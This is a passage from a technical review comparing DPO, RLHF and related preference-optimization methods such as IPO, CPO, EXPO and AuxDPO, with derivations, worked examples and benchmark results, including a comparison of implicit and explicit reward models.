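More labels would fix false certainty, but they can't help if the true preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but in the pooled data A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 67% of the time. No set of three rewards can reproduce this cycle. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF and DPO still agree, but both return the reference policy unchanged.

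IPO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption but still reduces each response to a single number. If the comparisons are evenly spread, all three responses in the cycle have a win rate of 50%, and IPO also returns the reference policy. If most comparisons are against C, B has the highest win rate and gains probability. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by treating IPO's optimum as a function of the preference table and the sampling distribution. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* reports that an online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD. Nash-MD aims to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which makes sense as a goal even when preferences form a cycle.

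Azar and colleagues also tested four responses, of which the first three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response, while DPO favoured the first, which beats the second 99% of the time but usually loses to the other two. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to that lopsided comparison. But if every pair is equally common, the exact Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by average win rate, which puts the fourth response first. DPO's choice therefore probably came from how the experiment sampled pairs or from incomplete optimization.

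### A reference policy that favours the rejected response

Let $\Delta r$ be the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. In the ratio of their optimal probabilities $Z$ cancels, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

The second term always favours the chosen response, but the first can outweigh it. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.2, and $\Delta r$ is 1. The log of the reference ratio is then −3.0.

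| β | $\Delta r/\beta$ | Log ratio in the optimal policy | Response the optimal policy favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2.0 | Rejected, by 7.4 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −1.0 | Rejected, by 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 7.0 | Chosen, by about 1,100 to 1 |

The optimal policy gives the two responses equal probability when β is about 0.33. Above that value, it still gives a higher probability to the response that people like less.

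Yang and colleagues present a theorem that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective if and only if the log reference ratio is greater than $-\Delta r/\beta$ for every pair in the data. When they checked this condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a standard preference dataset with β = 0.1, 45.5% of the pairs failed it. The average value of $\Delta r/\beta$ was 0.20, while the log reference ratios had a standard deviation of 46.69.

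At β = 0.1, an average of 0.20 means an average reward gap of 0.02, which implies that annotators choose the better response only 50.5% of the time. Real preferences are probably stronger than that, in which case the scale of the rewards makes the failure rate look too high. The huge spread in the reference ratios may also be due to differences in response length. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so 100 extra tokens with an average probability of 0.63 lower it by 46. In many of the failing pairs, the rejected response may simply be shorter.

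### Divergence or shared flaw

If the preference probabilities are accurate and the policy is unrestricted, the formula for the log ratio describes DPO's optimum as well as RLHF's. In the example with β = 0.5, DPO's best policy therefore also favours the rejected response by 2.7 to 1. Yang and colleagues concede in their appendices that the algebra works whatever the sign of the log ratio, and that RLHF's optimum favours the rejected response when their condition fails.

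Their proof that the methods diverge depends on a change in the data. They use the true preference probabilities to show that the methods agree when the condition holds, but switch to a single label for the pair to show that the methods diverge when it fails. With one label, DPO can always lower its loss by making the chosen response more probable, even when the reference policy already gives that response the higher probability. The reward model in RLHF also has no finite optimum with one label. The proof in effect compares DPO on one label with RLHF on the true reward.

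Yang and colleagues' argument is stronger when training stops early. DPO gives each pair a weight that shrinks as the implicit reward gap grows. In the example with probabilities 0.01 and 0.2, this hardly matters at β = 0.1, because the weight has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.43 when the responses become equally probable. But if the log reference ratio is −47, the weight has fallen to 0.009 by that point. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves a matching result about the loss. To rank that pair correctly, DPO must reduce its loss from 0.693 to about 0.009, so the loss can improve a great deal while the ranking stays wrong. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this "premature satisfaction".

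It is not clear that RLHF would escape in the same number of steps. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.01, the RL stage initially samples it about once in 100 tries. Yang and colleagues' comparisons include DPO and several related methods but no RLHF run, so they can't show how many steps RLHF would take.

Yang and colleagues also argue that the failure is easier to diagnose in RLHF, where developers can adjust β or improve the reward model, while the DPO loss curve doesn't show it. But DPO has the same β, and it already computes the log-probabilities of both responses at every step, so tracking how often the chosen response is the more probable one takes almost no extra computation.

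Developers should not necessarily want the chosen response to be more probable in every pair. Even a policy that almost always gives good answers will normally assign a lower probability to a specific good answer of 300 tokens than to a curt refusal. So most of what the theorem describes seems to be a property of the shared objective, and to be harmless in some pairs.

### Constrained preference optimization

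Yang and colleagues' remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for making chosen responses more probable than rejected ones. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with a margin $m$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)-m\big),\qquad m=\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

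The coefficient γ sets the strength of the correction, and γ = 0 gives ordinary DPO. In the example, the two reciprocals sum to 105. At β = 0.5, a γ of about 0.005 gives a margin of 0.5, just enough to make the two responses equally probable. Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough γ makes the chosen response more probable in every training pair. Responses of several hundred tokens can have probabilities below $10^{-40}$, for which the formula gives an extremely large margin. A working implementation presumably has to rescale the probabilities, perhaps by length.

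With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO scored 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2 after the correction for length, and DPO scored 25.1%. The gap was wider on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of real user queries, where CPO won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 28.9%. The 90% confidence intervals on Arena-Hard were 30.7–35.0 for CPO and 27.2–30.4 for DPO, which are only 0.3 points apart.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues deliberately made the reference policy worse. They fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses from part of the dataset, then used the result as both the reference policy and the starting point for training on the remaining pairs. The last two columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

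| Share of data used to corrupt the reference | Pairs that fail the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO's advantage of 8 to 12 points is large, and it fits the explanation that DPO's updates fade too early. These scores come from a newer judge, GPT-4.1, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. Corruption also lowered CPO's score, which was 34.0% with the same judge and an uncorrupted reference. Yang and colleagues don't report the equivalent score for DPO, so it is hard to say how much of the gap the corruption caused.

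A simpler fix is clipping, which replaces negative log reference ratios with zero. In the example with β = 0.5, the optimal policy would then favour the chosen response by 7.4 to 1. This version scored 23.9% with the uncorrupted reference, below CPO's 34.0%. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* nevertheless builds its method, HyPO, on a smoothed form of clipping. Both CPO and clipping change the objective, so neither restores an equivalence with the original RLHF.

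### The reference policy where it is already good

Hu and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even when the reference policy ranks every pair correctly. In the formula for the optimal policy, the correction $\Delta r/\beta$ depends on people's preferences but not on how good the reference policy is. Suppose people prefer one response 73% of the time, and the ideal policy would produce the two responses in that proportion, 2.7 to 1. If the reference policy produces them equally often, DPO with β = 1 reaches the ideal ratio. If the reference policy already has the ideal ratio, DPO applies the same correction again and ends at 7.4 to 1.

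Their theorem extends this to a broad family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. If the reference policy is ideal on some prompts and poor on others, no loss in the family can improve the policy where it is poor without making it worse on some prompts where it is ideal. The theorem assumes that each prompt has one pair of responses, and that at least one prompt where the reference policy is ideal has the same preference probability as one where it is poor. The result also depends on what counts as ideal. Hu and colleagues want a policy that gives responses in proportion to people's preferences, whereas the goal of RLHF is a high average reward, so a move from 2.7 to 7.4 counts as an improvement. Since exact RLHF has the same optimum as DPO, this is a criticism of their shared goal, not evidence that they differ.

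The loss they propose, EXPO, abandons the link with RLHF. In one version, the chosen response's share of the pair's total probability under the policy moves towards a weighted average of the label and the same share under the reference policy. In the earlier example, the reference policy's share is $0.01/0.21$, or about 5%. If that share has a weight of 0.2, the target is 59% for a true preference of 73%. With a single label it is 81%, so the target stays finite without early stopping.

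In a test with three responses and almost no weight on the reference policy, another version of EXPO recovered the ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while DPO and IPO both assigned all the probability to the first response. The results for language models are less clear. On AlpacaEval 2, EXPO had a higher length-corrected win rate than DPO (20.3% vs. 16.7%), but both had an uncorrected win rate of 14.6%.

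## When the model cannot express the optimal policy or the true reward

The derivation of DPO needs a policy class that contains the optimal policy, and RLHF needs a reward class that contains the true reward. Theorists call a class of models realizable if it contains its target and misspecified if it does not.

Shi and colleagues analyze cases where the policy class, the reward class, or both are misspecified. They assume unlimited Bradley-Terry labels and exact optimization, so limited capacity is the only source of error. They score a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

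| Policy class contains the optimal policy? | Reward class contains the true reward? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO tie |
| No | Yes | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, and online DPO cannot always close the gap |
| Yes | No | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| No | No | RLHF and DPO tie if the classes match, and online DPO can beat both; otherwise either can win |

The top row shows the standard equivalence, but the other rows are probably closer to practice. For example, OpenAI's InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, and developers with little hardware often train only a small part of the policy.

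### A policy class that is too small

Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a third of the time. The policy has a single adjustable parameter, θ:

$$\big(\pi(A),\,\pi(B),\,\pi(C)\big)=\frac{1}{e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}+1}\,\big(e^{\theta},\,e^{-\theta},\,1\big)$$

Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely. The log-probability of C is always halfway between those of A and B, so no value of θ can make both good responses more likely than the bad one.

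RLHF learns the true reward, because the reward class contains it, and then finds the highest-scoring policy in the policy class. DPO's policy belongs to the same class, so it can't score higher, and in this example it scores lower. Comparisons of A with C push θ up, comparisons of B with C push it down just as hard, and comparisons of A with B, which split evenly, hold it near zero. The DPO loss is therefore lowest at θ = 0, where the policy equals the reference and scores 0.67. At β = 0.1, RLHF can make B very unlikely and choose A almost every time, which earns a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.11, for a score of 0.89.

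The gap depends on how far the policy is allowed to move. At β = 1, the penalty for always choosing A would be 1.10, and RLHF would also stay at the reference policy. The result relies heavily on exact optimization. The slope of the RLHF objective is zero at θ = 0, so a real RL run that started there would move away only because of sampling noise.

Drawing new pairs from the current policy does not necessarily help DPO. In a second version of the example, A and B have a reward of 12, β is 1 and θ must stay between −2 and 2. Shi and colleagues give online DPO a sampling scheme designed to make its updates approximate RLHF's, but online DPO still ends at θ = 0 and scores 8.0, while RLHF ends at one of the limits and scores 9.9. Whenever online DPO moves towards A, the comparisons that involve B pull it back.

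### A reward class that is too small

If the rewards are again 1, 1 and 0 but the restrictions are swapped, the policy can be any distribution over the three responses, while the reward model must score C halfway between A and B. The labels favor both A and B over C, but scoring one above C forces the other below it. As with the policy earlier, the labels conflict, and the best fit gives all three responses the same score. Moving away from the reference policy then can't raise the learned reward, so RLHF's RL stage returns the reference policy, which scores 0.67.

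DPO does not use the weak reward model, so it can fit the labels exactly. At β = 0.1, its policy splits almost all the probability evenly between A and B and scores 0.96. The information lost through the reward model is an example of the loss that the data processing inequality allows.

### When both classes are too small

RLHF and DPO still perform equally well if the reward class matches the implicit rewards of the policy class, but online DPO can outperform both. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 24, 12 and 0, β is 1, θ must stay between −2 and 2, and the reward model has the matching restriction. The best available policy has θ = 2 and scores 20.3.

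In a fixed dataset with equal numbers of each pair, annotators choose B over C almost every time, which pulls θ down. Offline DPO and RLHF both settle at about θ = 0.76 and score 15.6. Online DPO compares responses from the current policy, so as the policy shifts towards A, B appears in fewer and fewer pairs and stops pulling θ down, and θ rises to 2. RLHF does worse than online DPO here because it fits its reward model only once, before the policy has moved, and uses the model's limited capacity on comparisons that later stop mattering. Refitting the reward model on new labels during training would presumably help RLHF in a similar way.

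If one class is larger than the other, either method can win, sometimes despite fitting the labels worse. In one construction, the true rewards are 1, 1 and 0 again, but the reward class contains only one function, which ranks A above C and C above B. This function fits the labels worse than equal scores would, but it pushes the policy away from C, so RLHF scores 0.73 and DPO 0.67. In another construction, RLHF has the larger reward class and fits the labels better than DPO but gets a lower score. The difference is only about 0.000005, which is enough for a proof but gives little indication of how much a developer could lose.

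Both methods return the best available policy for the reward they have fitted, so which policy is better depends on which fitted reward is better. Both constructions show that a lower loss on the labels does not reliably mean a better reward. For the case where the policy can represent everything the reward model can, Shi and colleagues derive a better measure, the squared error in reward gaps between the final policy's own responses. Reducing this error is equivalent to improving that policy.

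### Tests with frozen layers

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2-large, a model with 774 million parameters, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of prompts and answers labelled for safety. They used an existing model that scores harmlessness as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of the network's blocks, and the reward model by training only its output layer and last block. In the strong-reward condition, RLHF used the true reward.

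RLHF did better than online DPO with the true reward and a half-frozen policy, but worse with a weak reward model and a fully trainable policy. It also did worse when the reward model was weak and the policy was half-frozen, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the reward model being even weaker than the policy. The direction of these results matches the theory, but each condition had only three runs, and the experiments differ from the theory in several ways.

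- Online DPO received preference probabilities computed from the true reward, even when RLHF had to use the weak reward model. Its advantage in those conditions may therefore come from better labels as well as from avoiding a model with too little capacity.
- The weak reward model also learned from a limited dataset, so its errors need not all be due to the frozen layers.
- Nobody can check whether a half-frozen network excludes the optimal policy, or whether a fully trainable one includes it.
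- The RL stage used a regression loss on pairs of samples instead of PPO. In expectation this loss has the same gradient as the RLHF objective, up to a constant factor, but it is more stable than the algorithm that most RLHF comparisons use.

Shi and colleagues also say that DPO outperformed PPO in the film-review experiment because the reward model was weak, but DPO outperformed PPO there even when PPO used the true classifier's scores.

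### Why the policy has the harder target

The policy class may often be too small even when the reward class is adequate, because the two models must learn different things. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists, so the optimal policy must account for what is likely to follow.

The quantity it needs is a soft value function. Let $h$ be the prompt and the tokens so far. For a finished response, the value is the reward. For an unfinished one, it comes from the values one token later:

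$$V(h)=\beta\log\sum_{s}\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid h)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V(h,s)}{\beta}\right)$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $s$. The optimal policy then chooses tokens according to

$$\pi^*(s\mid h)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid h)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V(h,s)-V(h)}{\beta}\right)$$

The value is "soft" because it lies between an average and a maximum. When β is very large, it is close to the average reward of the reference policy's continuations. As β approaches zero, it approaches the reward of the best continuation that the reference policy can produce.

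A two-token response is enough to show the difference. The first token is P or Q, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. The second token is "good" or "bad", and the reward is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", regardless of the first token. The reference policy continues with "good" 90% of the time after P and 10% of the time after Q.

The reward depends only on the second token, so a reward model can ignore the first, but the optimal policy has to change the probabilities of both. At β = 1, the value after P is $\log(0.9e+0.1)=0.93$, and after Q it is $\log(0.1e+0.9)=0.16$. The optimal policy therefore starts with P 68% of the time. At β = 0.1, it does so 90% of the time. If the reference policy were equally likely to produce "good" after either token, the optimal policy would start with P half the time. The optimal probability of the first token thus depends on how the reference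 policy would continue, as well as on the reward.

Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size, and that this helps explain why developers can use fairly small reward models. The same difference between learning a policy and learning a reward explains why DPO needs far more comparisons than RLHF in their example.

However, RLHF's policy also has to represent the soft value function. Both methods end with the same kind of network, so a complicated target doesn't by itself favour RLHF. RLHF has an advantage when the network can't represent the target, because its RL stage optimizes the true objective over the policies the network can represent. DPO instead fits the labels as closely as it can, which may lead to a different policy.

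### A projection weighted by comparison counts

DPO's compromise also depends on which pairs the dataset happens to contain. Gopalan and colleagues prove that its projection onto the set $\mathcal{R}_\Pi$ of implicit rewards that the policy class can express weights each pair by how often annotators compared it:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}_\Pi}\;\sum_{i<j}n_{ij}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P^*_{ij}\,\|\,P_{ij}(r)\big)$$

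Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, $P^*_{ij}$ is the true preference probability, and $P_{ij}(r)$ is the preference probability under the reward $r$. If the set contains the true reward, every divergence can be zero at once, and the counts don't matter as long as the pairs connect all the responses. If it doesn't, reducing the error on one pair can increase it on another, and DPO puts more weight on the pairs that annotators compared most often.

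Their example uses the same one-parameter policy and uniform reference, now with rewards of 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. B is the best response, so θ should be negative. With β = 10, A's implicit reward is $10\theta$ higher than C's and $20\theta$ higher than B's.

If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO mostly has to match their true gap of 1, so $10\theta\approx1$ and θ ≈ 0.1. The same change that makes A more likely than C also makes B less likely. With equal numbers of each pair, the slope of the loss is zero when

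$$\sigma(20\theta)+\sigma(10\theta)=0.694$$

which gives θ ≈ −0.043. The remaining rows of the table follow from maximizing the RLHF objective directly, with and without the restriction on the policy.

| Policy | θ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and C | 0.10 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.97 |
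| DPO, equal counts | −0.043 | 0.319 | 0.348 | 0.333 | 1.01 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | 0.316 | 0.351 | 0.333 | 1.02 |
| Unrestricted optimum | – | 0.332 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 1.07 |

When the counts are lopsided, DPO makes the best response the least likely one and leaves the policy worse than before training. Noise and rare responses can't be the cause, because the labels are accurate and unlimited, optimization is exact, and the reference policy gives each response with probability one third. RLHF with a correct reward model can't leave the policy worse than before training. It can always keep the reference policy at a KL penalty of zero, so it moves to another policy only if that policy has a higher average reward.

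The changes in reward are small because β is large. Gopalan and colleagues find that DPO's average reward falls to 0.895 with β = 1, 50 comparisons of A with C, and 5 of each other pair. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once comparisons of A with C make up more than about 65% of the data.

The counts matter so much because RLHF uses different weights. For large β, Gopalan and colleagues show that RLHF's solution is approximately one natural gradient step (a gradient step that measures distance by the change in the policy, not in the weights). With the single parameter here, the step is

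$$\theta\approx\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,f)}{\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}=\frac{-1/3}{10\times 2/3}=-0.05,\qquad f=(1,-1,0)$$

where the covariance and variance are taken under the reference policy. This is a least-squares fit of $\beta\theta f$ to the true rewards, in which each response counts in proportion to its reference probability. DPO makes nearly the same fit if both responses in each pair come from the reference policy and the reward gaps are small enough for the sigmoid to be almost straight. Sampling from a uniform reference policy gives equal counts, which is why DPO comes close to RLHF in that row of the table.

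The example is therefore most relevant to developers who reuse a dataset whose pairs did not come from the reference policy. When pairs do come from the reference policy and β is large, a limited policy class reduces DPO's performance much less. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the counts were equal, and DPO did worse than RLHF because a small β allowed RLHF to move far from the reference.

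The RLHF row also assumes that the reward model has learned all three rewards. If only a few labels involve B, a real reward model will learn little about B, and RLHF could make a similar mistake.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a change to the DPO loss that aims to recover RLHF's solution without an RL stage. It adds a trainable offset δ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset, so the loss on a pair becomes

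$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)+\delta(y_w)-\delta(y_l)\big)$$

where $s_\theta$ is the implicit reward. Without a constraint, the offsets could explain every label and leave the policy with nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not change RLHF's step if someone added them to the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]=0$$

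In the three-response example, this condition requires A and B to have the same offset but lets C have a different one. The offsets cancel when A is compared with B, so the true gap of −1 between them gives $20\theta=-1$, or θ = −0.05. Setting the offset for A and B 1.5 higher than the offset for C fits the other two gaps exactly. Because all three pairs now fit, their counts no longer affect the answer.

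Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO's optimum approaches RLHF's as β grows, but the approximation can be poor at ordinary values of β. In their test with β = 1, AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.50 and an average reward of 1.20, while maximizing the RLHF objective exactly gives θ ≈ −1.0 and an average reward of 1.42. AuxDPO's reward is still much better than the 0.895 DPO gets with lopsided counts, but its θ is only about half of RLHF's. Developers often use an even smaller β, such as 0.1.

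They also fine-tuned three language models and tested them on two benchmarks. RewardBench 2 contains prompts with good and bad responses. MMLU-Pro contains difficult multiple-choice questions, and they turned each question into a pair with a right and a wrong answer. A model was correct on a pair if it gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. "Same domain" means the training and test pairs came from the same benchmark, and "transfer" means training used UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy from the untrained policy.

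| Model | Benchmark | Same domain: DPO | Same domain: AuxDPO | Transfer: DPO | Transfer: AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro | +57.1 | +63.3 | +8.2 | +14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench 2 | +56.0 | +66.7 | +14.3 | +32.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU-Pro | +39.6 | +45.8 | +6.3 | +12.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RewardBench 2 | +77.2 | +86.4 | +14.1 | +43.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU-Pro | +53.1 | +61.8 | +11.3 | +22.2 |
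| Qwen3-0.6B | RewardBench 2 | +55.1 | +65.3 | −8.2 | +18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, although IPO did slightly better than AuxDPO when Llama-3.2-1B transferred to MMLU-Pro. Models trained with AuxDPO also generated better answers than those trained with DPO. Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training on UltraFeedback, 27.1% after training with DPO, and 39.3% after training with AuxDPO.

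It is less clear that these gains come from correcting misspecification. If they do, they should be largest when few weights are trainable. Gopalan and colleagues varied the trainable share of the network and report that AuxDPO was significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last block or a small adapter. But the results in the table come from full fine-tuning, and those gains are also large. Either fully trainable models remain badly misspecified, or the offsets help in another way, perhaps by absorbing some of the noise in individual labels and so reducing overfitting. For large models, AuxDPO also enforces its constraint only approximately, one batch at a time, which weakens the link to the theorem.

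An RLHF run on the same data would help settle the question, since the theory predicts that AuxDPO will move towards RLHF's policy. But the comparisons include only DPO, IPO and DPOP, a DPO variant that discourages lowering the probability of chosen responses. AuxDPO also needs more memory. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it used about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

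### Constraints that come from training

Training constraints, as well as a network's architecture, limit the policies it can reach. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these constraints, which developers inevitably introduce, can also obscure the equivalence between DPO and RLHF. An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024), lists early stopping, weight decay, dropout and limited numerical precision among them. For instance, a single pass through the data at a fixed learning rate limits the model to policies it can reach in that number of steps.

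Hu, He and Wipf prove that DPO and RLHF can have different optima when both are limited to the same restricted set of policies, even if RLHF has the true reward. This happens because forward and reverse projections onto a set that doesn't contain the target generally give different policies.

They illustrate this with a policy over three responses, adding the same penalty, α times the sum of the squared probabilities, to the DPO loss and to the RLHF objective. With α = 0 the two policies were almost identical, and the distance between them grew considerably as α increased. The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the two objectives have different scales, so the same α can be a mild penalty for one and a strong one for the other. The penalty also differs from real weight decay, which acts on the network's weights rather than its output probabilities.

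The theorem creates a difficulty for the usual justification of DPO, because the early stopping that keeps DPO near the reference policy when each pair has only one label also removes the guarantee that DPO finds RLHF's optimum. Hu, He and Wipf conclude that DPO's good results in practice can't simply be credited to its connection with RLHF. Kong and colleagues begin to build a justification that doesn't depend on that connection by deriving the DPO loss from an estimation problem with Gaussian noise. Hu, He and Wipf give a similar derivation, though they don't believe that preference labels are really Gaussian. They argue that the same loss can follow from quite different assumptions, so developers should judge it by how it behaves under the constraints they actually use.

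In the terms of Shi and colleagues, the theorem describes a restricted policy class with a perfect reward model, which is the case that favours RLHF. A real reward model is also constrained by its own training time, weight decay and learning rate. If those constraints limited its scores in the same way that DPO's constraints limit the implicit reward, the two methods would agree again. But developers choose the settings for the two models separately, so there is little reason to expect this.

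## Implicit and explicit reward models trained on the same data

Implicit and explicit reward models use the same loss function and can be trained from the same language model on the same preference pairs. They then differ only in how they compute a score from the network's internal state, but this difference affects which new responses they rank correctly.

For any text, a language model computes a hidden representation, a list of numbers that encodes the text so far. An explicit reward model takes the representation $h(x,y)$ of the prompt with the finished response and multiplies it by a single vector of weights $u$, called a linear head:

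$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y)=u\cdot h(x,y)$$

An ordinary language model has a matrix in place of $u$, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the hidden representation gives that token's logit, a raw score that the model converts into a probability. Written out token by token, the implicit reward is

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y)=\beta\sum_{i}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

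Here $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $y_i$. The explicit score depends on the response only through its final representation, while the implicit score also depends directly on which tokens the response contains.

### The gap in ranking accuracy

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) measured how often each kind of model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. They fine-tuned three language models on three datasets: user comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's dialogue data, and UltraFeedback. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. The figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

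| Model | Training data | Held-out: implicit | Held-out: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2B | Anthropic | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-7B | Anthropic | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
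| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Anthropic | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

The implicit and explicit reward models did about equally well on held-out pairs, where the explicit model was ahead in 52% of runs. On the other datasets, it was ahead in more than 90%. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward trailed by 3 points on average under these distribution shifts, and by 7 at most. A poor fit to the training data doesn't explain this. With Gemma-7B and Anthropic's data, for example, the implicit reward was 3.6 points ahead on held-out pairs but 2 points behind on the other datasets.

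Lin and colleagues also used Gemma-2B to test changes in prompts and responses separately, since other datasets differ from the training data in both. In one test, the models learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then ranked summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but Llama-3-8B models wrote new responses and GPT-4 labelled them. The implicit reward was less accurate in both tests.

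The gap also affected policies trained with these rewards. Starting from a DPO-trained Gemma-2B, Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO. In each round, the policy generated eight responses per prompt, and a reward model selected the best and worst as the training pair. The starting policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 10.1%. It rose to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

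Lin and colleagues tuned each method separately and settled on one pass through the data for the explicit model and two for DPO, with different learning rates. This is fair to both methods, but it leaves open how much of the gap comes from the form of the reward rather than the training settings. Swamy and colleagues later also found lower accuracy for implicit rewards.

### Changes of wording and changes of domain

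Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause by separating changes of wording, which keep the meaning of the responses but alter the tokens, from changes of domain, which move to a different kind of task. They trained implicit and explicit reward models three times each from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

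In the first experiment, the models were trained on UltraFeedback. For the change of wording, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the held-out responses or translated them into French or Spanish. For the change of domain, the models ranked solutions to mathematics and coding problems. In the second experiment, the models were trained on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions. The change of wording used the mathematics problems from RewardBench, an older benchmark for reward models, and the change of domain used chat and code.

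| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Change of wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Change of domain | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Change of wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Change of domain | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better under both changes of wording, and the implicit ones did as well or better under both changes of domain. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards depend more on superficial features of the tokens. The RewardMATH result fits this conclusion well, since the implicit reward's accuracy fell from near perfect to little better than guessing on another set of mathematics problems.

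The UltraFeedback result is less clear. Under paraphrase and translation, the explicit models dropped 8.7 points and the implicit ones only 4.4, so the gap between them shrank. The gap was largest on the unmodified held-out pairs. Razin and colleagues argue that the held-out responses already test a change of wording, because they resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. This is plausible, but it makes the comparison between held-out and reworded responses a weak test of the theory.

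Razin and colleagues isolated the effect much better in a simpler experiment. They took prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, and wrote four chosen responses that express agreement and four rejected ones that express disagreement. After training, both kinds of model ranked these responses perfectly, even for new prompts. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked them correctly every time, but the implicit ones did so only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models preferred disagreement when the wording changed.

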